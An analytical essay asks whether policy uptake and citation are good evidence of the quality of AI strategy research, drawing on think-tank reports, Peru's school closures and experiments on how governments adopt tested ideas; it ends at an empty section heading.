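# Policy uptake and citation as measures of the quality of AI strategy research

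## What AI strategy research is and why it is judged by its influence

AI strategy research is the study of what governments, companies, funders and others should do so that advanced AI goes well. People at universities, non-profit institutes, think tanks, grant-making foundations and AI companies publish it as reports, legal memos, forecasts and policy proposals. Events rarely show clearly how good this work was, so people in and around the field often judge it by its influence. They ask whether a government, AI company or funder adopted an idea (its uptake), or whether a document from a government, international body or think tank refers to the research (a policy citation). Uptake and citation serve as proxies for the quality of the research, which nobody can measure directly.

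Questions in AI strategy research range from narrow to very broad. In the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research institute, director Ben Garfinkel lists some that his colleagues took up that year: what data governments need to understand AI's economic effects, which AI capabilities experts think would heighten biological risks, and why American firms increasingly build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. To answer the last, Amelia Michael estimated the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in both countries. The totals were similar, so she inferred that something other than cheap construction draws the firms there, perhaps subsidies or a hedge against delays in the United States. Broader questions include whether a state will launch a Manhattan Project for AI and how much companies will give up to make their systems safer.

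In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) describes strategy as research that informs interventions toward a goal. He proposes judging a plan, one of its main products, by how much trying to carry it out would, in expectation, improve important decisions. This test is reasonable but almost impossible to apply. It requires comparing the decisions people make with the plan to those they would have made without it, averaged across possible futures, but an observer sees only one set of decisions and one future.

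### Why events seldom give a verdict

The most obvious obstacle to judging whether AI strategy advice is good is the time it takes to find out. GovAI's founders started from the premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, which Garfinkel calls speculative for its day. Ten years passed before he could write that the transformation had begun, and that confirms the premise without showing whether the institute's advice about the transformation was good.

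Many of the events in question are also rare or happen only once. In a study of bioterrorism risk, GovAI's Luca Righetti considered what might happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He concluded that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. A sceptic might think the probability would stay at 0.15%. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is about 98.5% if the sceptic is right and about 90% if Righetti is right. A decade without one would therefore do little to show whose estimate is better, even though the two estimates lead to very different policies.

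Nobody can observe what would have happened if policymakers had received different advice. For example, in July 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. Judging whether the people who advised on the Code gave good advice would require knowing what companies would have done under a different code or under none.

Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Righetti notes that mitigations could lower the risk significantly. If companies read his estimate and tighten their safeguards, and no epidemic follows, that result is equally consistent with a false alarm and with a warning that helped prevent an epidemic.

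In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Neel Nanda contrasts this situation with his own field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. Interpretability is an empirical science, so researchers can often test their ideas about a network and find out if they are wrong. Strategic thinking relies on extrapolated trends and analogies, and Nanda finds it hard to tell whether the result is nonsense. He suspects that some researchers do well when they get feedback but form bad views of the big picture and never correct them, because they never see evidence strong enough to convince them. He therefore considers a good research record only weak evidence of good strategic judgement, and urges people to look for evidence about the judgement itself. This is sound advice, and influence is the most readily available candidate for such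 evidence.

AI strategy researchers do get some feedback, because their work often contains forecasts that can be checked against events. GovAI researchers surveyed experts and forecasters about AI and biological risk, and found that language models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected until after 2030. GovAI has also forecast how many AI models will exceed various amounts of training computation through 2028, which anyone will be able to check. But these forecasts are only inputs to advice, and a researcher could predict the number of models exactly and still recommend the wrong rule for them.

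### What people count instead

AI policy institutes describe their influence in their annual reports. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists over 30 publications in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), alongside briefings for Congressional staff, help with drafting model legislation, testimony before the European Parliament, and interviews with CNN, the *Financial Times* and other outlets. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. GovAI reports that its researcher Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the same Code, and that it seconded staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD. It also reports that companies and government bodies sent a growing number of requests for expert input, and that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship.

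Australia's Gradient Institute comes closest to a single score for policy influence. Its *Impact Report 2025* lists three figures under "policy influence": 12 advisory boards and working groups, 4 government submissions, and 80% of the Australian Government's AI guides for industry "shaped by Gradient".

Some signs of influence are closer to a decision than others. A media mention or a line of thanks shows that somebody noticed the researcher. For example, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, thanks Robert Trager of Oxford and GovAI and his team for their advice. A policy citation, which specialised databases now make easy to count, shows that the work reached the text or notes of an official document. A briefing shows that the researcher had access to policymakers. The signs closest to a decision are wording that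 enters a law or code, a public commitment by a company (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code of Practice), and a funder's change of priorities. Only these count as uptake in the strict sense, and they are the hardest to document. It is easier to report that a researcher took part in drafting a text than to show that a sentence in the final version would otherwise have been different.

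Several audiences rely on these signs. The institutes publish them in reports that also thank donors and set out plans for growth; GovAI names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its funders. Career advisers use them to tell newcomers whether the field is worth joining. In 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide to the most abstract end of the field, the first reason for entering is its "track record of influence". *AI strategy careers*, by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, concludes from a handful of major recent successes that the work is "a little tractable".

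An institute that exists to inform decisions can reasonably report whether it reached the people who make them. But inferring the quality of research from its influence is doubtful, and writers tend to do it in passing. Bill Simpson-Young, Gradient's chief executive, attributes the year's results to "the credibility, relationships and rigour that serious influence requires". Rigour is a virtue of research but relationships are not, and a figure of 80% does not measure how much each contributed. 80,000 Hours concedes that macrostrategy researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality, then replies that the research has already done good, because people now work on a wider range of AI risks than before. It does give a separate reason for calling this good, which is that covering more risks helps when nobody knows which ones will prove real. The argument depends on that reason,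 because influence alone would not show that the research had done good.

People in the field noticed early that the impact of their research was hard to see. Jade Leung gave a talk in 2019 called "How can we see the impact of AI strategy research?", and Stein-Perlman was still pointing readers to it in 2023. By late 2025, Leung was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Most tallies would count those positions as influence in their own right.

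### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Social policy researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to evaluators of public programmes, Carol Weiss said that a single study rarely changes the programme it examines. Ideas from many studies reach officials through staff briefings, expert commissions, the press and interest groups, and officials eventually take them for granted.

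Scholars who build on Weiss's work commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use of research, but her own lists were longer. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she set out seven meanings of "use". The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) credits her with four categories and other scholars with the term "symbolic". The three categories are enough here if symbolic use includes what she called tactical use, which is using research to support or attack a proposal.

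Use is instrumental when someone applies research directly to a particular decision. A likely AI example comes from California, where a state working group published a draft report on frontier AI models in 2025. LawAI sent comments in April on the report's scope and definitions, whistleblower protection, and liability and insurance. It recommended substantive changes and said it was satisfied with the final version in June, though its satisfaction does not prove that the comments changed the report.

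Conceptual use means that research changes how people think about an issue, without a specific decision that can be traced to it. 80,000 Hours traces the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration to researchers such as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were looking for neglected problems of enormous scale. "AI welfare" is now on the agenda at Anthropic.

In symbolic use, people cite research to back a position they already hold, or commission it to look diligent or to delay. In 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, LawAI published an analysis concluding that the proposal raised significant problems under the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what a budget bill may contain. Its memos circulated widely, but counting them would not show how they were used. An undecided staffer could have learned something from them, which would be instrumental use, while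 a staffer whose senator already opposed the moratorium could have cited them only to support that position, which would be symbolic use.

Some defend the symbolic use of research. The National Research Council points out that when policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged, so even a partisan citation brings research into the debate.

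Conceptual use seems to be the most common of the three. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes with approval Weiss's 1977 remark that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". A long-running study of US federal policymakers, which its researchers discuss in the William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence*, also supports this view. Direct use requires several conditions that are unlikely to occur together: a well-defined decision, someone with authority to make it, clear findings that arrive on time, and no strong political interest against them. The National Research Council reports one estimate that programmes chosen for their proven effectiveness received less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

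Influence is hard to count because the most common kind of use, the slow spread of ideas, leaves hardly any trace compared with adopted wording and citations. This spread also doesn't filter out bad ideas. Weiss warned that many of the ideas that spread this way are oversimplified or wrong, and that the process can amount to "endarkenment".

### How much a sign of influence can teach

Probability theory offers an exact way to ask what a sign is worth. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Here the hypothesis is that a piece of work is good, whether that means soundly reasoned or correct, and the ratio is how much more often decision makers adopt good work than bad. It turns the odds before seeing the sign into the odds after:

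posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a funder has 100 strategy reports, of which 20 are good and 80 are bad. If governments adopt 30% of the good reports and 10% of the bad ones, they adopt 6 good reports and 8 bad ones. Adoption is useful evidence of quality, since it raises the chance that a report is good from 20% to 43%, but most of the adopted reports are still bad.

If governments instead adopt 15% of the good reports and 15% of the bad, the ratio is 1. They adopt 3 good reports and 12 bad ones, so the odds that an adopted report is good are still 1 to 4. The funder learns nothing about a report's quality from its adoption, however important the resulting laws are. If governments preferred the bad reports, perhaps because they were more convenient, the ratio would fall below 1 and adoption would be evidence that a report is bad.

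The real ratio depends on why people adopt research. According to Weiss, officials cite evidence partly to show colleagues and the public that they are good decision makers. A weak study serves that purpose equally well, which moves the ratio toward 1. But she also thought that where several groups of similar power compete, a group whose case rests on flawed analysis is easier to defeat, which raises the ratio.

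Signs that share a cause also count for less than their number suggests. If a briefing, an acknowledgment and a citation all stem from one official's trust in one researcher, multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence.

In the first version of the example, governments pass over 70% of the good reports and 90% of the bad ones, so the likelihood ratio for an absence of uptake is about 0.78. A report that nobody adopted therefore has a 16% chance of being good, only slightly below the initial 20%.

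## The argument from influence to quality, and where the two come apart

Strategy research can be good in three ways. Its reasoning can be sound, so that its conclusions follow from the evidence its author had. Its conclusions can be correct, meaning its claims are true or the option it recommends is the best one. And it can improve decisions, meaning that people decide better on average with its advice than without it. This last is Stein-Perlman's test for a plan.

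Research can be well reasoned, correct, or useful to decision-makers without being either of the other two. The experts who did not expect language models to cross certain biological capability thresholds until after 2030 may have reasoned well from what they knew, but they were wrong, and a government that relied on them would have prepared too late. Suppose a columnist predicts that a ban on some AI product will fail because all bans fail, and the ban does fail. Her prediction was correct, but her argument was poor and no official decided anything differently because of it. Suppose an analyst misplaces a decimal point and recommends that governments audit AI companies' safety tests every five years, when his figures support an audit every six months. If a government had planned no audits, his advice improves its decision, even though his reasoning is unsound and his recommendation is not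 the best one.

Adoption can be direct evidence only of soundness. The officials who adopt an idea usually have the same evidence as everyone else, so they can check whether the argument for it holds up, but not whether the idea will prove correct. They also rarely record what they would have done without it.

### Five premises

People who treat influence as a sign of quality seldom spell out their reasoning. In full, it needs five premises:

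1. The people who adopt research can tell sound work from unsound work.
2. They have reason to prefer sound work.
3. The research caused the adoption.
4. What they adopted is what the researchers proposed.
5. The researchers did not shape the work to win adoption.

Officials may judge some advice better than the researchers who wrote it, because they know about constraints that researchers miss. For example, a licensing scheme for AI models may look sound, but an official may know that the agency meant to run it has four technical staff and cannot hire more. Advice that nobody can use has a defect, since it cannot improve a decision. A government's refusal to adopt advice can therefore expose a flaw that an academic reviewer would not see.

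Officials also have reason to care about soundness, because they take the blame when a policy fails. Even a politician who only wants a respectable source to cite does better with one that can withstand criticism. *Not influential but useful* (On Think Tanks, 2024) notes that British parties invoke the Institute for Fiscal Studies whenever they want to defend the economics of their policies. Presumably they do this because voters and journalists trust it. But the same article gives reasons to doubt that politicians always want sound work. In the US Congress, Democrats invite liberal think tanks to testify and Republicans invite conservative ones. Politicians can also hide behind a think tank when its idea fails, which makes a bad choice less damaging to them.

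Causation is harder to defend. On Think Tanks holds that political, economic and social factors always outweigh the evidence and explain most of the observed influence. This seems too strong. Politics may determine that there will be an AI law, but somebody still has to define which models it covers, and a research institute may be the only place with a definition ready. Even without causation, a match between policy and research can be evidence that the research is sound. If competent officials reach the same conclusion as a report they never read, their agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, though the report gets no credit for improving their decision.

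It is easier to check whether a policy matches a paper's proposal, because laws and company commitments are usually public. Researchers sometimes help write the final text, as GovAI and LawAI staff did with the EU's Code of Practice. Officials may improve a proposal by changing it, but its adoption is then evidence about the revised version.

Researchers can also shape their work for its audience without making it worse. Stein-Perlman recommends looking for "affordances", actions that a government or company would be happy to take but would not think of by itself. Finding them requires understanding the actor's incentives and how it thinks. A researcher who picks a question because a ministry will decide it next month, and answers it in two pages, has shaped the work without changing its conclusion. Quality suffers when the wish for adoption changes the conclusion or leads the researcher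 to leave out unwelcome findings. The temptation to do so is greater where funders reward influence.

Influence can carry some information about quality even if the premises don't always hold. In the earlier example, governments adopted 30% of good reports and 10% of bad ones, and an adopted report had a 43% chance of being good. Suppose instead that they judge reports on the merits only half the time, and otherwise adopt 20% of them regardless of quality. They then adopt 25% of the good reports and 15% of the bad ones. The chance that an adopted report is good falls to 29%, not far above the 20% that the funder started with.

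### Influential or ignored, correct or mistaken

Research can be influential or ignored, and correct or mistaken. If "good" means correct, the original example with 100 reports gives these numbers:

| | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 | 8 |
| Ignored | 14 | 72 |

Nobody knows the real numbers. But even in this example, where governments are three times as likely to adopt a correct report as a mistaken one, they ignore most correct reports because they ignore most reports. That part of the example is realistic. *Behavioral Science*, an article on the credibility of decision models, reports that Saul Gass, as president of the Operations Research Society of America, found that officials used far less than half of the models the US federal government had funded, at a cost of several hundred million dollars. The government had paid for these models, so a strategy paper that nobody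 in government requested may well be less likely to be used.

Institutes hope to report research that is both adopted and correct, though officials might have made the same decision without it. Mistaken research can also be adopted and become prominent. For example, politicians cited Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt to support austerity before other economists found a spreadsheet error in it.

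Ignored research is harder to study, because people mostly remember the warnings that came true. On Think Tanks lists several examples, including think tanks' opposition to Brexit, the Iraq War and European austerity after 2008. These examples show that well-funded research can fail to change a decision, but not how often ignored research is right, because hardly anyone collects the warnings that proved wrong.

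Ignored work can also influence policy later. Chilean think tanks preserved democratic ideas under Pinochet's dictatorship. An evaluator who counted policy uptake in 1985 would have found almost none, but these ideas inspired the government that took power in the 1990s.

### Peru's closed schools

On Think Tanks also gives the example of Peru's school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government closed the schools in March 2020 and did not require them all to reopen until March 2022. For most of that time, the education minister was a former director of GRADE or the Instituto de Estudios Peruanos (IEP), two of the country's leading think tanks. These appointments would have scored highly in a tally of influence, yet most schools stayed closed despite warnings of dire consequences.

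On Think Tanks itself writes that the think tanks and other education experts were "unable to develop and communicate a convincing case" against the school closure, so it would be too generous to say that the government ignored a strong case from them. A column in El País (2021) credits UNICEF, the parents' group Volvamos a Clases and various experts with pressing for reopening. *El largo camino para el retorno a la presencialidad* (Tarrillo Ruiz, 2022), a master's thesis on the delay, finds little public debate about reopening in 2020 and dates the first demands from organised groups to March 2021. In January 2022, GRADE's senior researcher Hugo Ñopo was arguing that the country should take risks to reopen (GRADE, *Hugo Ñopo in La República about going back to school in 2022*, 2022), but the government had already scheduled the return for March.

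The ministry had also tried to reopen some schools. *El retorno a clases. La ruta del Estado* (Cuenca, 2021) is an insider's account by Ricardo Cuenca, an IEP researcher who was minister from November 2020 to July 2021. In June 2020 the ministry issued a rule to reopen rural schools, but the assembly of regional governments opposed it and nobody put it into practice. After a second rule in October, 832 rural schools returned to in-person classes by the end of the school year, although the teachers' union asked the ministry to repeal the rule. Another 4,324 schools returned between April and July 2021. By this account, even a minister who agreed with the case for reopening could not reopen schools alone. Cuenca has an interest in defending his record, and the El País columnist writes, less charitably, that education ministers stressed the importance of reopening only after they had left office.

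Calling the warning "correct" also needs care. In its *Estudio Virtual de Aprendizajes (EVA) 2021* (2023), Peru's education ministry (Minedu) compared second-year secondary pupils with similar pupils from earlier years. Reading scores fell by 16 points between 2019 and 2021, after hardly changing over the previous four years. Maths scores fell by 13 points, after rising by almost 10 points a year. Pupils took the tests at home, so only the 48% of the year group with a device and an internet connection could take part. These pupils had been better readers than average in primary school, so those the ministry could not test may have lost more.

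Some of the damage was less lasting than feared. UNICEF, quoted by Tarrillo Ruiz, had warned that a long closure could jeopardise two decades of progress. But Peru's reading and science results in the 2022 international PISA tests were stable compared with 2018, according to Minedu's *Resultados nacionales PISA 2022* (2023). Fourth-year primary reading results were back at their pre-pandemic level by 2024. Second-year secondary maths results took longer to improve, and Minedu's *ENLA 2025* (2026) records their first improvement since the closures.

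The closures probably also saved lives. In *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025) modelled the epidemics of 74 countries with the closures that took place and with schools open throughout. They estimate that the closures prevented about 42,800 deaths in Peru, or 20% of those that would otherwise have occurred (95% interval 10% to 29%). Advice to Peru never to close its schools may therefore have been mistaken, depending on how one weighs those deaths against the lost learning.

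The usual demand in 2021 was for a gradual return, which the model did not test. Across countries, the share of deaths prevented had no clear relation to the length of the closure. The median estimate was 26% for Japan, which closed its schools for five weeks, and 20% for Honduras, which closed them for more than 70. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that Peru might have kept much of the benefit with a shorter closure. The case for reopening also became better supported over time. Nobody had studies of learning during the pandemic in March 2020, but by December 2021 Peru's central bank could cite four, including one from Switzerland and one from Brazil (BCRP, 2021).

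The advice to reopen gradually in 2021 was probably correct. The government was slow to follow it because Peru had the world's highest Covid death rate, its governments kept changing, it did not start vaccinating urban teachers until September 2021, and the regional governments and the union resisted. None of these facts counts against the research, though the late and unconvincing case for reopening does. An evaluator who knew only that the government had not followed the advice could not have told which of these explanations mattered.

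### Usefulness as a rival standard

On Think Tanks concludes that people should judge think tanks by their usefulness instead of their influence. Think tanks supply evidence and ideas, train future officials and give opponents a place to talk, and they can do this well even when a government decides against them. This standard avoids the need to prove that research caused a decision, and it does not penalise an institute for political events outside its control.

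However, a think tank can be useful for reasons unrelated to sound research. The article's own list of useful functions includes lending credibility to politicians' proposals, giving funders access to powerful people and taking the blame for blunders. An unsound report can lend credibility or take the blame, and giving funders access doesn't require a report.

The suggested ways of monitoring usefulness also closely resemble the usual signs of influence. Guy Lodge, then at the British think tank IPPR, took notice if funders turned down new project ideas too often, if the government did not call his staff in at least every week or two, or if the progressive media stopped picking up their work. These are sensible warning signs for a manager, but treating them as evidence of research quality assumes that funders, officials and journalists can recognise good research and want it.

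A more promising version is to ask the people who used the research. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's essay, Eli Lifland suggests choosing one person whose actions the work should inform and asking them whether it did. Their answer could show whether the research changed a decision, which a citation count cannot. Stein-Perlman agrees that this would work for someone who acts optimally on the information they have, but he expects most people to fall short of that and to misjudge what they most need to know. An official may sincerely praise a report that addressed the wrong question if that was the question she had asked. Her praise is good evidence that the report served its reader, but someone else still has to check its reasoning.

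### Influence when the idea is wrong

A simple formula helps to separate influence from quality:

expected effect of advice = probability that people follow it × change in the value of their decision if they do

The second term is negative when the advice makes the decision worse. More influence is therefore better only if the advice is good, since raising the probability from 10% to 40% quadruples the expected harm of bad advice as well as the expected benefit of good advice.

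This matters in AI strategy because people often don't know whether the second term is positive. In a 2021 essay that Stein-Perlman quotes, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser wrote that the field lacked the strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals were worth the effort, or even "net-positive". If a researcher gets better at promoting such a goal, a funder can see the influence grow without knowing whether it does good.

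Influential mistakes are somewhat more likely to be corrected than obscure ones, because they attract scrutiny. But obscure mistakes do little harm, and critics can examine a paper before a government acts on it. Influence also reflects skills that deserve credit, such as explaining an idea clearly and knowing when a decision is due. These skills are valuable when the advice is good, but they also make someone with bad advice more dangerous.

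Whether an influential mistake does harm also depends on what would have happened without it. The government had planned no audits, so the analyst who misplaced a decimal point did good by leading it to require one every five years. But his influence could still have been harmful if the five-year rule satisfied legislators who would otherwise have passed a six-month rule the following year.

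## Whether governments adopt the better-supported idea

It is hard to test whether the people who adopt AI strategy research can recognise sound work and prefer it, because nobody has an independent measure of which reports are sound. This is easier to test with city governments, which sometimes run an experiment on an idea before deciding whether to keep it. An outsider can then compare the strength of the evidence with the decision.

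### Seventy-three trials in American cities

Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to public services, helped US cities improve the letters and emails they send to residents. These small changes, which economists call nudges, were meant to get more people to pay an overdue sewer bill, for example, or turn up for a police entrance exam. The cities tested the nudges in randomised trials, in which chance decided who received the new version. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 of these trials in 30 cities and asked each department whether it had used a tested nudge since the trial. They got an answer for every trial, though it took a year.

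The conditions for adopting good ideas were unusually favourable. City staff had helped to design the nudges and had cleared legal and political obstacles before the trials began. The changes were cheap, and BIT gave each city a short, non-technical report on the results. Some staff still remembered the results years later, and their recollections were correct in 14 of 15 cases.

Even so, the cities adopted only 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27%. DellaVigna and colleagues had also asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to predict the results. Their average forecast for overall adoption was 32%, which was close. They did much worse at predicting which nudges the cities would adopt:

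| Type of trial | Nudges adopted | Adoption rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% | 47% |
| Smallest third of effects | 4 of 24 | 17% | 13% |
| Middle third | 7 of 25 | 28% | 32% |
| Largest third | 9 of 24 | 38% | 49% |
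| New letter or email | 6 of 52 | 12% | 30% |
| Existing letter or email | 14 of 21 | 67% | 41% |

The cities were almost as likely to adopt a nudge that had failed in their own trial as one that had clearly worked. They adopted nudges with large effects more often than nudges with small ones, but there were too few trials for the difference to be statistically significant.

### How much adoption revealed about a nudge

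These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. If a "good" nudge is one with a positive and statistically significant effect, the ratio is 30/25, or 1.2. Someone who thought a nudge had a 50% chance of being good should raise that to about 55% after learning that the city adopted it. Comparing the largest third of effects with the smallest third gives 38/17, or about 2.2, which would raise 50% to about 69%. The second comparison favors the cities because it leaves out the middling nudges, which are hardest to judge.

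Neither ratio is precise. Treating the trials as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.6 for the first ratio and 0.8 to 6.3 for the second. The chance that an adopted nudge is good could therefore be from 37% to 72% on the first measure and from 44% to 86% on the second. Both ranges include 50%, at which adoption would provide no information about whether a nudge is good. A useless nudge may also do well in a trial by luck, so if officials knew nothing about a nudge beyond its trial, their decision is even weaker evidence of whether it works than of how it did in the trial.

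The forecasters expected adoption to be much more informative. Their predictions for the largest and smallest effects imply a ratio of 49/13, or 3.8, which would raise a probability from 50% to 79%. In the earlier funder example, an adopted report had a 43% chance of being good. With the ratios from the cities, that chance would be 23% or 36%.

A city's decision not to adopt a nudge was almost no evidence of whether the nudge worked. The cities chose not to adopt 70% of the nudges with significant positive effects and 75% of the rest, so someone who thought a nudge was 50% likely to work should lower that estimate only to about 48% after learning that a city had not adopted it.

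### Organisational inertia

The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted 67% of the nudges that changed an existing message and 12% of those that needed a new one. The forecasters expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its routines already provide for. Somebody already sends the annual tax letter, for example, so changing its wording adds little work, whereas a new letter requires somebody to take on an extra task every year. After 46 of the 52 trials with new messages, the city sent nothing. The gap was just as large for emails and texts, so printing costs don't explain it. It also appeared among trials in the same city, so differences between well-run and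 badly run cities don't explain it either. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked 62 city employees what would help them adopt a successful nudge, priority from decision makers ranked first of seven options and stronger evidence ranked last.

Cities seem to have some ability to judge evidence, but inertia obscured it. Where a message already existed, cities adopted 9 of the 10 nudges with significant positive effects and 5 of the other 11. Successful nudges were thus about twice as likely to be adopted, so learning that a city adopted a nudge would raise a 50% belief that it worked to 66%. Where the message was new, cities adopted 1 of 23 successful nudges and 5 of 29 others. Chance could easily explain that reversal, so it doesn't show that cities prefer failures. But the results for existing messages suggest that officials can use evidence when little else stands in the way. In six of the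 trials that compared several nudges, the city adopted one, and in five of those six it chose the most effective.

Needing a new routine counts somewhat against a nudge, since advice that nobody can use is defective. But the cities had already managed to send the new messages once, and they still dropped two that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. Overall, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every nudge with a positive effect.

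The trials may also have influenced departments in ways that a count of adopted nudges leaves out. Some departments used similar wording elsewhere or began running their own trials. This looser adoption resembles what Weiss called conceptual use. It was more common after a statistically significant result and did not depend on whether the message already existed. The finding is tentative because it relies on what city staff happened to mention.

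### Evidence that officials respond to research

Other experiments show that research can change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities were using some kind of reminder 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance of using one by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors went, so the invitation raised it by about 4 points.

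The study by Hjort and colleagues is good evidence that research can cause adoption, but it doesn't show that mayors can tell good research from bad. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the adoption rate for bad ideas, and no mayor heard a confident talk about a policy that doesn't work. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have had a similar effect. If so, the mayors might also have adopted a useless policy if the same presenter had recommended it.

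Their other experiment tested judgement more directly. They asked 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, to guess how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, and then showed most of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their guess to the study's result. They gave larger studies more weight, but not as much more as they should have. Under simple assumptions, a study's weight relative to one's existing belief should be proportional to its sample size. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight. A study across the United States had 37.9 times as many participants as one in Michigan, and they gave it 5.4 times the relative weight.

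In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found similar errors among about 400 people recruited mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants predicted how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented results that were better or worse than their prediction, and predicted again. They gave more weight to good news than to bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, someone with these biases would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. An error of that size would rarely make a bad programme look better than a good one. The researchers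 in the sample were not clearly less biased than the policymakers.

Participants did respond to uncertainty when dividing real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wider margins of error for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the money, and those who saw larger estimated effects gave them 7.1 points more.

Officials also rely on things other than measured effects. Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended it. That is more than the average effect of 4.4 points in the estimates for conditional cash transfers that Vivalt and Coville collected, leaving out those below 0 or above 10. A local expert may know something the studies missed, so this trust isn't necessarily a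 mistake, but it makes adoption evidence about the expert's judgement as much as about the research. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies, even though observational studies are usually weaker evidence of cause and effect.

The most favourable evidence comes from a funder. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, reviewed 43 early awards by Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within the US aid agency USAID that tied larger grants to stronger evidence. Of these awards, 22% supported innovations that later reached more than a million people. Five innovations produced $281 million in benefits, a return of at least 17 to 1 on the $16 million cost of all 43 awards. According to a summary of the research in NYU Abu Dhabi's *Is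 Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), innovations were more likely to spread if they were cheap, if a large business or government already had a way to distribute them, and if development economists had helped test them rigorously.

So better-tested ideas did spread further here, but a correlation among 41 innovations can't show that testing was the reason, since capable teams may be better both at running trials and at finding customers. Running a trial also doesn't mean that the result was good. Kremer discloses that he is the fund's scientific director and helped to develop some of the innovations. There are signs of inertia here too. DellaVigna and colleagues report that innovations with an existing distribution channel were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one.

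### From reminder letters to AI policy

AI strategy has no equivalent of a trial result. An official who reads Righetti's estimate of the risk from bioterrorism can check the arithmetic and ask other experts about the assumptions, but she can't run an experiment to see who is right.

Weak evidence makes adoption less informative even if officials reason perfectly. In the model that DellaVigna and colleagues use, an official combines the evidence with what she already believed, and the weight she gives the evidence is

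variance of prior belief / (variance of prior belief + variance of the evidence)

Less precise evidence has a larger variance and so gets less weight. The cities behaved as if they gave the median trial 13% of the weight and their prior beliefs the rest. Surveys, analogies and extrapolated trends are less precise than a trial, so a rational official should give them even less weight. Good and bad reports then have more similar chances of adoption, and the likelihood ratio falls toward 1 even if nobody makes a mistake.

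However, many officials have no firm beliefs about AI, and the formula gives more weight to evidence when prior beliefs are uncertain, so these officials would be easier to persuade. This would help sound reports only if the officials could also tell which reports were sound. The Brazilian experiment suggests that officials notice differences in the strength of evidence but underrate them.

Inertia probably affects AI policy too. A proposal to add one question to a form that AI companies already file is easier to adopt than a proposal for a new licensing agency, regardless of which has the better argument behind it. Comparing their uptake would mostly show which one required less administrative change. Uptake should be more informative about the quality of the ideas when a government has already decided to act and is choosing between competing versions, such as three definitions of the models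 that a new law will cover. This resembles the cities' choice between several nudges, though that evidence comes from only six trials.

AI companies also adopt research, and the forecasters expected firms to follow evidence more than cities do. DellaVigna and colleagues list only a few studies, with mixed results. In a study of 132 football makers in Pakistan, 14% adopted a more efficient technique after researchers provided evidence for it. A group of Indian textile plants was using 46% of the recommended management practices nine years after consultants introduced them.

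### Whether higher stakes bring closer scrutiny

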